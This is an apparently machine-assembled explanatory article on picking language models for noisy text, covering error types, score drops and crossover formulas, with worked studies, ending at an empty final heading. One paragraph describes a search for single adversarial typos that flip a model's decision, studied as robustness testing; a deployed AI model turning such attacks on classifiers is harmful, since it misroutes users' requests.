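# Choosing a language model for noisy input: when a strong baseline is enough and when a noise-robust model is needed

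## What are input noise, a strong baseline and a noise-robust model?

Language models that handle messages from the public receive text with typing errors, misheard words and missing accents, yet developers mostly compare models on text without errors. Anyone choosing a model for such work needs to know how well each candidate performs on clean text and how much of that performance it keeps when the text contains errors. The model that performs best on clean text can also lose more of its performance than the others.

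A customer-support team might want a model to send each incoming message to billing, delivery or technical help. Researchers call this task intent classification. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (Ganesh, Dozier and Seals, 2026) gives the example of a voice assistant that must map "Set an alarm for 7am" to the category for setting alarms before it can do anything else. Suppose model A sends 92% of cleanly written messages to the right desk, and model B 86%. When customers mistype one word in ten, A falls to 84% and B to 83%, so A still gets more messages right even though its accuracy drops much more.

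Model A is the strong baseline, the candidate that scores highest on clean text and has no special provision for noise. Model B is a noise-robust model, one whose score falls little when errors appear, whether because of its design, size or training. If customers made more typing errors, B might outscore A, and the noise level at which that happens is the crossover point. The team can also train A on a mixture of clean and corrupted text (noise training), or use a separate program to correct the text before it reaches A (a correction step).

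### Where the errors come from

Input noise means unintended errors in the text a model receives. The most familiar kind is the keyboard slip, which has four forms. A customer typing "refund" may hit a neighbouring key (replacement, "refynd"), hit an extra one (insertion, "refundf"), miss one (deletion, "refnd") or type two letters in the wrong order (transposition, "reufnd"). *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that typing errors follow patterns and presents a program that imitates them. Transpositions, for instance, often involve letters typed by different hands. English readers judged an average of 10 of 15 corrupted sentences natural when the program followed the keyboard layout, and about 5 when a simpler program made the same four kinds of error without regard to the layout.

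Language learners make slips too, but they also make errors of grammar and word choice, as in "I am wait for a refund". *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts* (Náplava, Popel and colleagues, 2021) took error frequencies from collections of writing that annotators had corrected. The error rate was 4.7% of tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks) in essays by native English-speaking students and 11.7% in one collection of learners' English. Second-language writers also seem to make more spelling errors than native writers, but in similar proportions across categories, according to an older classification cited in *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025).

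People sometimes leave out accents and capitals from habit, and Náplava and colleagues note that Czech writers may omit accents on purpose. Even a deliberate omission can create ambiguity the writer didn't intend, so it makes sense to count it as noise. In Portuguese, for example, *avó* means grandmother and *avô* means grandfather, but a customer who types without accents writes *avo* for both. A missing capital can similarly make it unclear whether a writer means Apple the company or the fruit.

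The four slips are also defined for typing in which each key produces a letter. Japanese and Chinese writers usually type the sound of a word and then pick the characters from a list, so a wrong pick produces a correctly written word that the writer didn't mean. For example, a writer who types the Japanese *hashi* for "chopsticks" can pick the character for "bridge" by mistake. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) points out that most research on typing errors concerns English. The results of that research may not apply to wrong character choices.

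Speech recognition errors can also produce valid sentences that a spelling checker won't flag, as when a caller's "I can't log in" becomes "I can log in". Korean is especially vulnerable to such errors because many of its word elements are a single syllable written as a single character. *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026) covers 1,206 transcripts that were wrong by exactly one character. In 87.6% of them, the error was in a content word rather than a grammatical particle.

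Text read from scanned documents can contain characters mistaken for others that look similar. *TokSuite* (2025), a study of how different ways of splitting text affect models, includes cases where the letter O becomes a zero and the letter I becomes a one, as in "1NV0ICE" for "INVOICE". Words can also go missing, because a recogniser drops them or a hurried customer skips them. Losing "not" from "I did not get the parcel" reverses its meaning, and the message may no longer read as a complaint.

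A model that handles one of these kinds of noise may not handle the others. In *Beyond Clean Text*, Sijan, Rifat and colleagues (2026) make this point about speech-recognition and typing errors in Bangla, which they test separately.

### What does not count as input noise

A deliberate attack can look exactly like a typo, but an attacker chooses the typo for its effect. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) measured the effects of both random and chosen typos on Laya, a model that picks one option from a list the caller supplies. In Portuguese, random typos in 10% of the words lowered the accuracy of a version trained further on the task from 97.3% to 94.4%. A search for the single typo in each input that most reduced the model's confidence in its original answer changed 27.5% of 200 decisions. In English, the search turned "open temperature" into "open temprature", which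 changed the model's decision from a weather query to playing music. The random-typo and attack results aren't strictly comparable, since the first counts wrong answers and the second counts changed answers. Still, the gap is wide enough that a team would badly overestimate its losses from careless customers if it relied on attack results, or underestimate its losses from attackers if it relied on random typos.

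Wrong training labels, which researchers often call "label noise", are a separate problem from input noise. For example, a billing complaint may be free of typos but filed under delivery in the training data, so the model learns from the wrong label. Noise training instead corrupts the text on purpose and keeps the correct label.

Harmless rephrasing isn't input noise either. "Where is my parcel?" and "My parcel hasn't arrived" should go to the same desk, and a model that treats them differently has a weakness, but neither message contains an error. Robustness benchmarks sometimes test both typos and paraphrases, so the support team may learn little from a general robustness score about how well a model handles typos.

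### Models and their scores

Language models process text as tokens, which are whole common words or fragments of rarer ones. According to *perturber* (2026), a description of a tool for altering test inputs, typos do harm partly because they can split a familiar word into fragments that rarely appeared together in the model's training data.

An encoder model, such as BERT, reads a whole text and labels either the text or each of its tokens. A decoder model, such as Llama or GPT, writes its answer one token at a time. Both can be used for the same task. For example, Sijan and colleagues used both to find the words in Bangla news that signal an event, such as an arrest or a flood. The encoder models marked those words in the sentence, while the decoder models wrote out the words and the event type in a fixed format.

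The simplest measure of success is accuracy, the share of answers that are right. It can mislead when some categories are rare. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in the textbook chapter *Logistic Regression*, give the example of a system that sorts 367 emails into urgent, normal and spam. It gets 268 right, an accuracy of 73%. But it finds only 8 of the 16 urgent emails (a recall of 50%), and of the 19 it marks as urgent only those 8 really are (a precision of 42%). F1 combines the two:

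F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score for the urgent emails is 0.46. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores of all categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. In this example it is 0.61, well below the accuracy, because the system does best on spam, which makes up most of the mail. A support team that cares about its few urgent messages should look at macro-F1, or at the urgent category by itself.

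Translation needs a different measure because a sentence can have many acceptable translations. BLEU scores a model's output, usually from 0 to 100, by how closely its words and short phrases match those in a human translation. The score isn't a percentage of correct sentences, so a BLEU point isn't equivalent to a point of accuracy.

### Drop and noisy score

Whatever the measure, a model's clean score is its result on error-free test data, and its noisy score is its result on the same task at a stated noise level. Two further figures follow from these:

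- drop = clean score − noisy score, in percentage points when the scores are percentages
- relative drop = drop / clean score

For the support team's invented pair, with one word in ten mistyped:

| | Clean score | Noisy score | Drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 92% | 84% | 8 points | 8.7% |
| Model B | 86% | 83% | 3 points | 3.5% |

B's score drops much less than A's by either measure, but A still scores higher on noisy input. The noisy score reflects what customers experience. Out of 1,000 mistyped messages, A misroutes 160 and B misroutes 170. At this noise level, B's smaller drop does not make up for its lower starting score.

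The same thing happens with real models. Zhao and colleagues tested three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen models on text with an average of one typo per ten words, and averaged the results over several tasks and languages. The small model scored 27.9, 5.7% below its score on clean text. The medium model scored 44.5, 8.2% below. Ranking the two by relative drop would put the small model first, although it scored nearly 17 points lower. The large model scored 47.2 and also lost 5.7%, so it would tie with the small one. These figures imply absolute drops of about 1.7 points for the small model and 2.9 for the large.

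A program that sends every message to billing has a drop of zero, which makes it perfectly robust but useless. Weak models come close to this because their scores have little room to fall. Ganesh and colleagues therefore discuss noise only for the 28 of their 41 models that got more than 30% of the clean test messages right. A small drop is a reason to look at a model's noisy score, but it can't replace that score.

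Papers report drops in different ways. Ganesh and colleagues give percentage points, whereas *TokSuite* and Zhao and colleagues give relative drops, so a "5%" drop in one paper may be a larger loss than a "5%" drop in another. Averages can also be misleading. Sijan and colleagues calculate the noisy score by averaging the results on speech transcripts and on text with simulated typing errors. For BanglaBERT Large, an encoder model for Bangla, this gives a drop of 14.6 points in macro-F1, but the separate drops were 10.6 points on the transcripts and 18.7 on the typing errors. A team whose customers only type would want the figure for typing errors.

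### What "10% noise" can mean

A noisy score also depends on how its authors counted the noise. Suppose the support team receives 1,000 messages of 20 words each, with five letters to a word. "10% noise" could then describe any of these conditions:

| What the 10% refers to | Effect on the 1,000 messages |
|---|---|
| Words edited, in every input | 2 wrong words in each message, no message clean |
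| Words edited, each word with an independent 10% chance | about 2,000 wrong words, about 120 messages clean |
| Inputs affected, with one typo each | 100 wrong words, 900 messages clean |
| Word error rate of a speech recogniser | 2,000 word errors, some of them missing or added words |
| Characters, each with an independent 10% chance | about 8 wrong words in each message |

The harshest of these produces about 80 times as many wrong words as the mildest. All of the units except the share of inputs affected are used in the studies above or in speech recognition. Sijan and colleagues use the share of words corrupted, at 10, 20, 30 and 40%. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* uses the chance of an error in each character, and a 10% chance puts an error in about 41% of five-letter words.

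Even when typos are counted per word, studies apply the rate differently. Zhao and colleagues multiply the number of words by the typo rate and round to the nearest whole number, so at a rate of 10% a four-word message gets no typos and a seven-word message gets one. Short messages are common in this kind of work. The voice-assistant requests in Ganesh and colleagues' noise tests, for example, average 6.8 words. Náplava and colleagues instead let the share of edited tokens vary from sentence to sentence, as it does in the corrected writing they started from.

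Word error rate, a measure from speech recognition, is the number of substituted, missing and added words in a transcript divided by the number of words spoken. If a caller says "I want to cancel my order" and the transcript is "I want to council order", one of the six words is substituted and one is missing, so the rate is 33%. The rate can exceed 100% because added words count too. It is also an average over many calls, so a rate of 10% may mean that most transcripts are nearly perfect and a few are unusable.

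Whether noise is measured as a share of words or a share of messages can decide which model to choose. Model A loses 8 points when a tenth of the words in every message are mistyped. If only 10% of the messages are that noisy and the rest are clean, A loses 0.8 points overall and scores 91.2%, against 85.7% for B. The team therefore has to measure the noise in its own traffic in the same unit as the test results it relies on.

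## At what noise level does a more robust model overtake a more accurate one?

A more robust model overtakes a more accurate one once the accurate model has lost its head start. In the support team's case, model A's lead over model B shrinks from 6 points on clean messages to 1 when customers mistype one word in ten, because A loses 8 points and B only 3. B takes the lead when this condition holds:

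drop of A − drop of B > clean score of A − clean score of B

The condition applies to any two models and any kind of noise, since it only restates that B's noisy score is higher than A's. To find the noise level at which it starts to hold, the team also has to know how each model's score falls as noise increases. The simplest assumption is that a model's score falls by the same number of points for every extra percentage point of noise.

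### If the scores fall in straight lines

Under that assumption, a model's score at noise level x is

score(x) = a − bx

where a is the clean score and b is the slope, the number of points the model loses per percentage point of noise. Let a1 and b1 belong to the strong baseline and a2 and b2 to the robust model. The lines meet where a1 − b1x = a2 − b2x, which gives the crossover point:

x* = (a1 − a2) / (b1 − b2)

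Model A loses 8 points as the share of mistyped words rises from 0 to 10%, or 0.8 points per 1% of words, while B loses 0.3 points per 1%. At these rates, A's lead of 6 points on clean text shrinks by 0.5 points per 1% and disappears at 12%, where both models score 82.4%. A is the better choice for the team if its customers mistype less than 12% of words, and B is better if they mistype more.

The estimated crossover is sensitive to small errors in the scores. If B had scored 82% on the noisy test instead of 83%, the crossover would move to 15% of words, and if B had scored 84%, it would move to 10%. An error of one point is quite likely in a test of 1,000 messages, where a score near 83% has a standard error of about 1.2 points. The estimate is most sensitive when the slopes are similar, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

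If the stronger model also has the smaller slope, the lines never meet at any positive noise level. Zhao and colleagues, for example, tested Google's Gemma models in three sizes. The 12-billion-parameter model had the highest clean score, about 61.4, and lost the fewest points, about 2.3, when 10% of words had typos, so neither smaller model overtakes it. The 4-billion-parameter model had a clean score of about 51.4 and lost 2.9 points, while the 1-billion-parameter model started at 23.8 and lost 2.4. For these two, the formula puts the crossover at more than 400% of words, which is impossible. The slopes must come from drops in points, because the relative drops (5.7% and 9.9%) would make the 4-billion-parameter model look like the more robust of the two.

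Brom and Weigang tested two models where the more robust one does overtake the more accurate one. Their further-trained version of Laya got 97.3% of clean English requests right, and Jev, a commercial model of the same type, got 96.1%. When they added a mixture of typos, swapped words and missing punctuation, with typos in 10% of the words, Laya fell to 93.9% and Jev to 94.8%. Laya started 1.2 points ahead but lost 0.34 points for each 1% of words with typos, while Jev lost 0.13, so straight lines through these scores cross at about 6% of words. The scores at 20% (91.6% and 94.3%) give almost the same answer. But with typos alone in 10% of the words, Laya was still ahead, by 94.9% to 94.7%, and the lines cross at about 12%. The crossover therefore depends on the kind of noise as well as on the two models. The gaps are also small, and 0.2 points is two requests in a test of 1,000.

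With more than two candidates, there can be several crossovers. *Neural Machine Translation for Coptic-French*, a 2025 study, compares copies of two base translation models trained with different amounts of noise. For one of the two, the copy trained with 10% noise scored highest on lightly damaged text, the 50% copy on moderately damaged text, and the 100% copy on the most damaged text. A team comparing several models can calculate the crossover for each pair or, more simply, plot each model's score against noise and pick the one that scores highest at the noise level of the team's own data.

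### If only some of the inputs are noisy

So far every message has had the same share of mistyped words. A support team is more likely to receive many clean messages and some bad ones, for instance because customers on phones make most of the errors. Let p be the share of inputs that are noisy, Gc the baseline's lead on clean inputs, and Gn the robust model's lead on noisy ones. The baseline gains (1 − p) × Gc from the clean inputs and loses p × Gn on the noisy ones. The robust model wins overall when p × Gn is larger than (1 − p) × Gc, which means when p is above

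p* = Gc / (Gc + Gn)

Suppose the noisy messages have 20% of their words mistyped. If accuracy falls linearly with noise, A scores 76% on them and B scores 80%, so Gn is 4 points. Gc is still 6 points, so p* is 6 / (6 + 4), or 60%. B is the better choice only if more than 60% of the messages are that noisy. With 30% of words mistyped, B leads by 9 points on the noisy messages and p* falls to 40%. With 10% mistyped, A is ahead on the noisy messages too, so it is the better choice whatever share of the messages is noisy.

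The formula needs only each model's measured scores on clean and noisy inputs, four in all, provided the noisy test inputs resemble those in the traffic. It doesn't assume that scores fall in straight lines.

Drummond and Holte (2005) applied the same reasoning to classifiers in *Cost Curves*. They plotted a classifier's overall error rate against the share of inputs that belong to one of two classes. The plot is a straight line between the classifier's error rates on the two classes, and the better classifier changes where two lines cross. On a set of Japanese credit applications, the lines for a simple one-rule classifier and a more complex decision tree crossed where 44.5% of applications deserved approval. The dataset had that same share, so the two would have had equal error rates in an ordinary test on it. At a bank where a higher share deserved approval, the simple classifier would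 have made fewer mistakes. Drummond and Holte therefore insist on using the share expected in deployment, whatever the share in the test data.

Their method can also weight some errors more heavily than others, and so can the mixed-traffic formula. If misrouting a noisy message is twice as bad as misrouting a clean one, perhaps because the sender finds it harder to explain the problem again, Gn counts double. In the example with 20% of words mistyped, p* then falls from 60% to 6 / 14, or about 43%.

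### When the average noise level is enough

The two formulas agree in these examples. If 60% of messages have 20% of their words mistyped and the rest are clean, the average is 12%. If 40% of messages have 30% mistyped, the average is again 12%, which is the crossover from the straight-line formula. (This assumes messages of similar length.)

They agree because A's lead over B is also a straight line, 6 − 0.5x. One message with 30% of its words mistyped reduces that lead as much as three messages with 10% each. The total doesn't depend on how the errors are spread over the messages, so the team only has to estimate the average error rate.

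When scores don't fall in a straight line as noise increases, the better choice of model can depend on how the noise is spread across inputs as well as on its average level. Zhao and colleagues gave a Gemma model mathematics problems with typos in 10, 40 and 70% of the words, and it scored 53.8, 42.7 and 38.8. Its score fell 11.1 points between the first two levels but only 3.9 between the last two. A hypothetical rival that scored 48, 45 and 42 at the same levels would beat Gemma by 45 to 42.7 if every problem had typos in 40% of its words. If half the problems had typos in 10% of their words and half in 70%, the average noise level would still be 40%, but Gemma would average 46.3 and the rival 45.

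A curve that flattens, like Gemma's, gives a higher score on mixed inputs than on uniform inputs with the same average. A curve that gets steeper does the opposite. That would describe a model that copes with one or two errors per message but fails when there are more. In either case the team has to multiply each model's score at each noise level by the share of traffic at that level, and add up the results:

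expected score = (share at level 1 × score at level 1) + (share at level 2 × score at level 2) + …

### How straight are the lines in practice?

The evidence is mixed, and depends partly on the unit of noise. Náplava and colleagues found that performance in grammatical analysis, name finding and translation fell roughly linearly as the share of edited tokens rose to 30%. When Zhao and colleagues tested the same Gemma model on other tasks, its scores also fell almost evenly on general-knowledge questions and on logical inference (from 55.8 to 49.3 to 43.2). In reading comprehension, the decline slowed (from 76.6 to 64.9 to 61.9).

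Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, fitted curves to nine embedding models. These turn a sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. The researchers measured how closely the models' similarity scores matched human ratings while they corrupted the text. For these models, the fitted curve is an exponential:

score(x) = a × e^(−kx)

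Here k is the decay rate and x is the share of words or characters corrupted, written as a fraction. When they deleted words at random, all nine models had nearly the same decay rate, between 1.41 and 1.57. Models with exactly the same rate keep the same ratio between their scores at every noise level, so the one that leads on clean text always leads. When they replaced random characters, the rates ranged from 5.68 to 8.70, and curves with different rates can cross. The crossover is then

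x* = ln(a1 / a2) / (k1 − k2)

The nine scores on clean input ranged from 0.80 to 0.88. The pairing most favourable to a crossover would be one where the model scoring 0.88 declines fastest as noise increases and the model scoring 0.80 declines slowest. Their scores would cross when about 3% of characters are replaced. With word deletion, they would cross when about 60% of words are deleted, beyond the 50% at which the tests stopped. So for these models, character errors could change the ranking at quite a low level, but missing words are unlikely to change it.

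Although the fitted curve is exponential, losses under word deletion grew almost linearly at first. The models lost 11 to 13% of their clean scores with 10% of words deleted, and 35 to 37% with 30% deleted. Under character noise, they lost 37 to 49% with 10% of characters replaced. At that rate, scores would reach zero before 30% of characters were replaced, so losses must slow as more characters are replaced.

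Some of the bend comes from measuring noise by the share of wrong characters. Doubling the chance of an error in each character from 10% to 20% raises the share of damaged five-letter words only from about 41% to 67%, because many of the extra errors fall in words that already had one. If a model's score falls by the same amount for every damaged word, plotting it against the share of wrong characters will therefore give a curve. It makes sense to use the share of damaged words in the straight-line formula.

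Tao and colleagues found the same contrast between word and character noise in 18 decoder models, though it was weaker. For those models they measured how much the next-token probabilities changed, and a change in probabilities doesn't always change the answer. A team therefore can't use this result to predict how far such a model's accuracy will fall.

Even a modest curve in how accuracy falls as noise increases can shift the crossover. In Brom and Weigang's Portuguese test, Laya scored 97.3% on clean requests, 93.9% with the mixed noise at 10% of words and 93.0% at 20%. Jev scored 95.0%, 93.9% and 93.4%. Straight lines between the clean and 20% scores would put the crossover at 17% of words, but the models were already level at 10%.

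Scores may not even fall steadily as noise increases. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) reports tests of three models on multiple-choice law questions with a typo in every fourth, third or second word. All three did worse with typos, but some did not get steadily worse as the typos became more frequent. With so few models, this is only preliminary evidence, and small differences may be due to chance. Still, if two models' scores change irregularly, their curves can cross more than once, and a formula based on two points per model would not reveal this.

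### The study that proposed the rule

Common advice is to use a strong baseline when noise is low and a robust model when noise is high. Hu, Vennam and colleagues (2023) gave this advice in *A Comparative and Experimental Study on Automatic Question Answering Systems*, after a small experiment at the University of Massachusetts. They compared four encoder models that are now several generations old: BERT-base; RoBERTa, which improves on BERT's training; ALBERT, which has far fewer parameters than BERT; and DistilBERT, which is 40% smaller than BERT. They also planned to test T5 and BART but lacked the computing power.

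The models answered questions from SQuAD, a dataset in which each answer is a short stretch of text in a Wikipedia passage. Hu and colleagues damaged the passages but not the questions, either by jumbling the letters of some words ("statue" became "taetsu") or by deleting words. They used noise levels they called 5, 10 and 15%. Their main measure was F1, calculated here from the words that the model's answer shares with the correct answer.

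| Model | Clean | Jumbled 5% | Jumbled 10% | Jumbled 15% | Deleted 5% | Deleted 10% | Deleted 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 91.8 | 89.9 | 87.8 | 85.6 | 88.6 | 85.5 | 83.2 |
| ALBERT | 88.7 | 86.5 | 84.2 | 82.7 | 86.1 | 83.0 | 81.2 |
| BERT-base | 86.3 | 86.1 | 83.7 | 82.5 | 85.9 | 82.6 | 80.2 |
| DistilBERT | 85.7 | 83.0 | 80.8 | 79.1 | 82.5 | 80.3 | 78.9 |

RoBERTa has the highest score in every column. All four models keep the same order, so no weaker model overtakes a stronger one at any noise level tested. These results support choosing the strong baseline at all of those levels. The advice to choose a robust model at higher levels is an extrapolation.

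The table below uses the straight-line formula to extrapolate from the clean scores and the scores at 15% noise to the level where each model would catch RoBERTa. RoBERTa's score drops 6.1 points under jumbling and 8.5 under deletion.

| Model | Drop, jumbling | Catches RoBERTa at | Drop, deletion | Catches RoBERTa at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT | 6.0 | never (above 100%) | 7.5 | about 45% |
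| BERT-base | 3.8 | about 35% | 6.1 | about 34% |
| DistilBERT | 6.6 | never | 6.8 | about 52% |

Even the earliest of these crossovers is at more than twice the highest noise level tested. The estimates also vary widely with the noise level used to calculate them. For BERT-base under jumbling, the estimated crossover is 35% using the scores at 15% noise, 40% using those at 10%, and 17% using those at 5%. For DistilBERT under deletion, the scores at 5% give no crossover, because its score had fallen slightly more than RoBERTa's at that level.

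ALBERT and BERT-base came closest to changing places. ALBERT's lead in F1 shrank from 2.4 points on clean text to 0.25 at 15% jumbling. Its lead in exactly correct answers, a stricter measure, fell from 3.4 points to 0.01, or one question in a test set of about 10,600. Straight lines through the F1 scores would cross at about 17% jumbling, so one further noise level might have shown BERT-base overtaking ALBERT, though the top of the ranking would not have changed.

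### Problems with the experiment

It isn't clear what the percentages mean. Hu and colleagues say they chose 5, 10 or 15% of the passages and altered 5% of the words in each. At the highest level, this would damage only 0.75% of all the words, yet RoBERTa lost 6.1 points overall under jumbling. If its score on the untouched passages didn't change, it must have lost about 41 points on the damaged ones. A drop that large from jumbling one word in twenty isn't plausible. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, Qwen models lost only about 5 points on reading comprehension with typos in one word in ten, although jumbling a whole word is worse than an ordinary typo. Perhaps the percentages really describe words, or perhaps the models also did worse on the untouched passages.

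Scores on the untouched passages could have fallen because Hu and colleagues damaged the training data in the same way as the test data. Each noise level therefore has its own model, so the results don't show how a model trained on clean text performs on noisy text. The damage may also have introduced wrong labels. SQuAD records where each answer starts as a character count from the beginning of the passage, so deleting an earlier word moves the answer. The method description doesn't mention updating these positions. If the researchers didn't update them, the models learned some wrong answers, and part of the drop came from those labels rather than from noisy input.

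Training was also only a single pass through the data, and Hu and colleagues report no repeated runs with different random seeds. A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) trained a large RoBERTa model with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. The standard deviation of the score was only 0.16 points on one task built from SQuAD, but about 18 points on a task with little training data. RoBERTa's lead over BERT-base is at least 2.7 points at every level, so it would probably hold with other seeds. The smaller differences are much less certain, and the crossovers depend on them. BERT-base's losses under jumbling look particularly erratic, at 0.2 points for the first step, 2.4 for the second and 1.2 for the third.

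The written conclusions also conflict with the tables. Hu and colleagues write that RoBERTa degrades least under jumbling and DistilBERT least under deletion, but in their tables BERT-base loses the fewest points in both cases, on both F1 and exact match. Elsewhere they call RoBERTa's F1 decline the worst. A reader who relied on the text would pick DistilBERT as the robust alternative, although it has the lowest score at every noise level.

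### What is left of the rule

The advice about low noise doesn't depend on this experiment, because a baseline that leads on clean text must still lead when there is little enough noise, provided scores change gradually. The threshold can vary widely, however. For Laya and Jev it was about 6% of words with mixed noise, and Náplava and colleagues found thresholds of up to about 5% of tokens when they compared ordinary models with versions adapted to noise.

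Switching to a more robust model at high noise makes sense only for some pairs of models. The stronger model has to lose more points to noise than its rival, as the encoder models did in Sijan and colleagues' Bangla experiment. At a noise level the traffic actually reaches, that extra loss also has to exceed the stronger model's lead on clean input. Among the Gemma models, the strongest lost the fewest points, so more noise is no reason to switch.

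Both models may already be too inaccurate to use at the noise level where the more robust one overtakes the other. If the straight-line declines in the 2023 study did continue, DistilBERT would catch RoBERTa under deletion at an F1 of about 62, down from 86 for DistilBERT and 92 for RoBERTa on clean text. A team that needed an F1 of 80 would have had to reject both models at a much lower noise level, and would do better to look for another model or reduce the noise.

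## Has a robust model been seen to beat a stronger one?

Yes, several studies from 2025 and 2026, besides the comparison of Laya and Jev, found that a model with a lower score on clean input did better on noisy input. But the margin was sometimes small, and in Sijan and colleagues' detailed comparison of encoder and decoder models on Bangla news, it disappeared when the researchers trained the stronger model on noisy text as well.

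### Finding events in Bangla news

The models had to find the word that signals each event, called its trigger, and name the event type. In "The injured student was successfully rescued", "injured" is the trigger for an injury. A sentence can have several triggers. In one about a university hall that cancelled a student's place over allegations of torture, "torture" signals an attack and "allegations" signals an accusation. The study has 40 event types, including arrests, elections and disease outbreaks. An answer is correct only if it gives both the exact trigger and the right type.

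Annotators labelled 9,979 sentences for the study, 5,320 from newspapers and 4,659 from automatic transcripts of television news on YouTube. The researchers set some of these aside to make three test sets:

- **Clean news:** 816 newspaper sentences.
- **Transcripts:** 954 sentences from the broadcasts, with the speech recogniser's real errors.
- **Typing errors:** the same 816 newspaper sentences, with simulated errors in 10, 20, 30 or 40% of the words. The program imitates Bangla typing on an English keyboard, including wrong neighbouring keys, letters that sound alike and badly joined consonants.

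Sijan and colleagues report no word error rate for the transcripts, so a team can't tell whether its own transcripts are more or less noisy than these.

The encoders were BanglaBERT and the multilingual XLM-R, each in two sizes. The decoders were two Llama 3 and two Gemma 3 models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained all of them on the task. An encoder needs only one pass per sentence, but the decoders had to answer a separate question for each of the 40 event types. The more successful prompt included a definition of the event type with each question. The definition of an injury, for example, gives sample triggers and excludes people who die of their injuries.

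### Results after training on clean news

The table shows macro-F1 scores for the larger model of each family after training on newspaper sentences only. The decoders' prompts included the definitions. The typing-error score is the average over the four noise levels.

| Model | Clean news | Transcripts | Typing errors | Drop, transcripts | Drop, typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R Large | 70.6 | 56.9 | 61.4 | 13.7 | 9.2 |
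| BanglaBERT Large | 68.9 | 58.3 | 50.3 | 10.6 | 18.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.6 | 59.5 | 53.7 | 1.0 | 6.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.6 | 55.2 | 54.6 | 2.4 | 3.0 |

Gemma was 10 points behind XLM-R Large on clean news but 2.6 points ahead on transcripts. Llama's score fell by only 2.4 points on transcripts, but it had been so far behind on clean news that it still scored below both encoders.

On typing errors, XLM-R Large stayed ahead of both decoders by about 7 points or more, although its score dropped more than theirs. BanglaBERT Large fell behind both. If scores fall linearly, the average over the four levels equals the score when 25% of words contain errors, and both decoders overtake BanglaBERT Large at about 18%. By the same calculation, Llama would catch XLM-R Large only at about 53%, and Gemma never would. A team that compared the decoders only with BanglaBERT might therefore switch to a decoder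 for badly typed text, even though XLM-R Large would be a better choice than either.

Gemma's win on transcripts also depended on the definitions in the prompt. Without them it scored 53.9, lower than all four encoders. But its average drop over the two kinds of noise was smaller without the definitions (2.9 points, against 4.0 with them), so a team that chose the prompt with the smaller drop would have chosen the worse prompt.

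The 2.6-point lead is also uncertain. The transcript test averages fewer than 20 examples per event type. Because macro-F1 weights all types equally, one more correct answer for a type with five examples can raise the overall score by about half a point. Sijan and colleagues report one score for each model and test set, without a margin of error, so another training run might have produced a larger lead or none.

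### How many inputs would have to be transcripts?

Even if the lead is real, Gemma is the better choice only for a service that handles mostly transcripts. XLM-R Large leads by 10.04 points on clean news (Gc) and Gemma by 2.61 on transcripts (Gn), so the formula for mixed traffic gives

p* = 10.04 / (10.04 + 2.61) = 0.79

Gemma is better than XLM-R Large if more than about 79% of the inputs are transcripts. With equal numbers of transcripts and newspaper sentences, XLM-R Large would lead by about 3.7 points.

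If BanglaBERT Large is also a candidate, the share of transcripts above which Gemma scores highest rises from 79% to about 88%. BanglaBERT Large scores slightly lower than XLM-R Large on clean news but slightly higher on transcripts, so it is the best of the three when transcripts make up between about 54% and 88% of inputs.

These percentages are approximate, partly because the macro-F1 score on a mixture of inputs can differ from the weighted average of the separate scores. This is because the F1 score for each event type depends on the total numbers of right answers, misses and false alarms.

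The clean and transcript tests also contain different sentences. Broadcasters use different vocabulary from newspapers, and the transcript sentences are shorter, averaging 11.5 words against 14.1. A model trained on newspapers might do worse on broadcasts even if the transcripts had no errors, so the drop on transcripts may not be due to recognition errors alone. The typing-error test doesn't have this problem, because it uses the same sentences as the clean test.

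### Results after training on transcripts too

Sijan and colleagues then added 3,705 transcript sentences to the 4,504 newspaper sentences used for training and validation, and retrained the models.

| Model | Clean news | Transcripts | Typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R Large | 71.2 | 69.3 | 62.3 |
| BanglaBERT Large | 68.8 | 69.4 | 52.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 65.6 | 65.4 | 59.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.0 | 66.4 | 61.6 |

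XLM-R Large gained 12.4 points on transcripts and lost nothing on clean news. It leads both decoders on both kinds of text, so it is the better choice for any mixture of the two. A team with a few thousand labelled transcripts would have had no reason to replace it. The extra sentences nearly doubled the training data and also exposed the models to broadcast language, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from training on recognition errors.

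The transcripts helped the encoders much less on typing errors. XLM-R Large gained 0.9 points there and BanglaBERT Large 2.2, while Gemma gained 5.5 and Llama 7.0. Llama is now only 0.7 points behind XLM-R Large on typing errors, averaged over four noise levels. Its score also falls more slowly as errors increase. If both scores fell in a straight line, Llama would overtake XLM-R Large when about 28% of words had errors. That is within the tested range, so Llama may already score higher at the higher noise levels. Few teams would face so many typing errors, though. Even the learners' English described earlier had errors in only about 12% of tokens.

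### Errors in the trigger and errors around it

The researchers also checked whether it matters which words are misspelt. They split the sentences with 40% of words corrupted into those where the trigger was misspelt and those where only other words were. In "The injured student was successfully rescued", an error in "injured" puts the sentence in the first group, and an error only in "student" puts it in the second. They compared the models in pairs with a statistical test that uses only the cases where one model was right and the other wrong.

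When the trigger was misspelt, the decoders did better than the encoders, and the larger decoders did so consistently. When the errors were only in the surrounding words, most differences were not statistically significant. In the cases that were significant, XLM-R often beat one of the smaller decoders. Sijan and colleagues suggest that large decoders use the rest of the sentence to infer the meaning of a damaged word.

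XLM-R Large can still score higher overall on typing errors because the decoders' advantage applies to a minority of cases. Even with 40% of words corrupted, most triggers are probably intact, and the overall score also includes the three lower noise levels.

### How far the Bangla results apply

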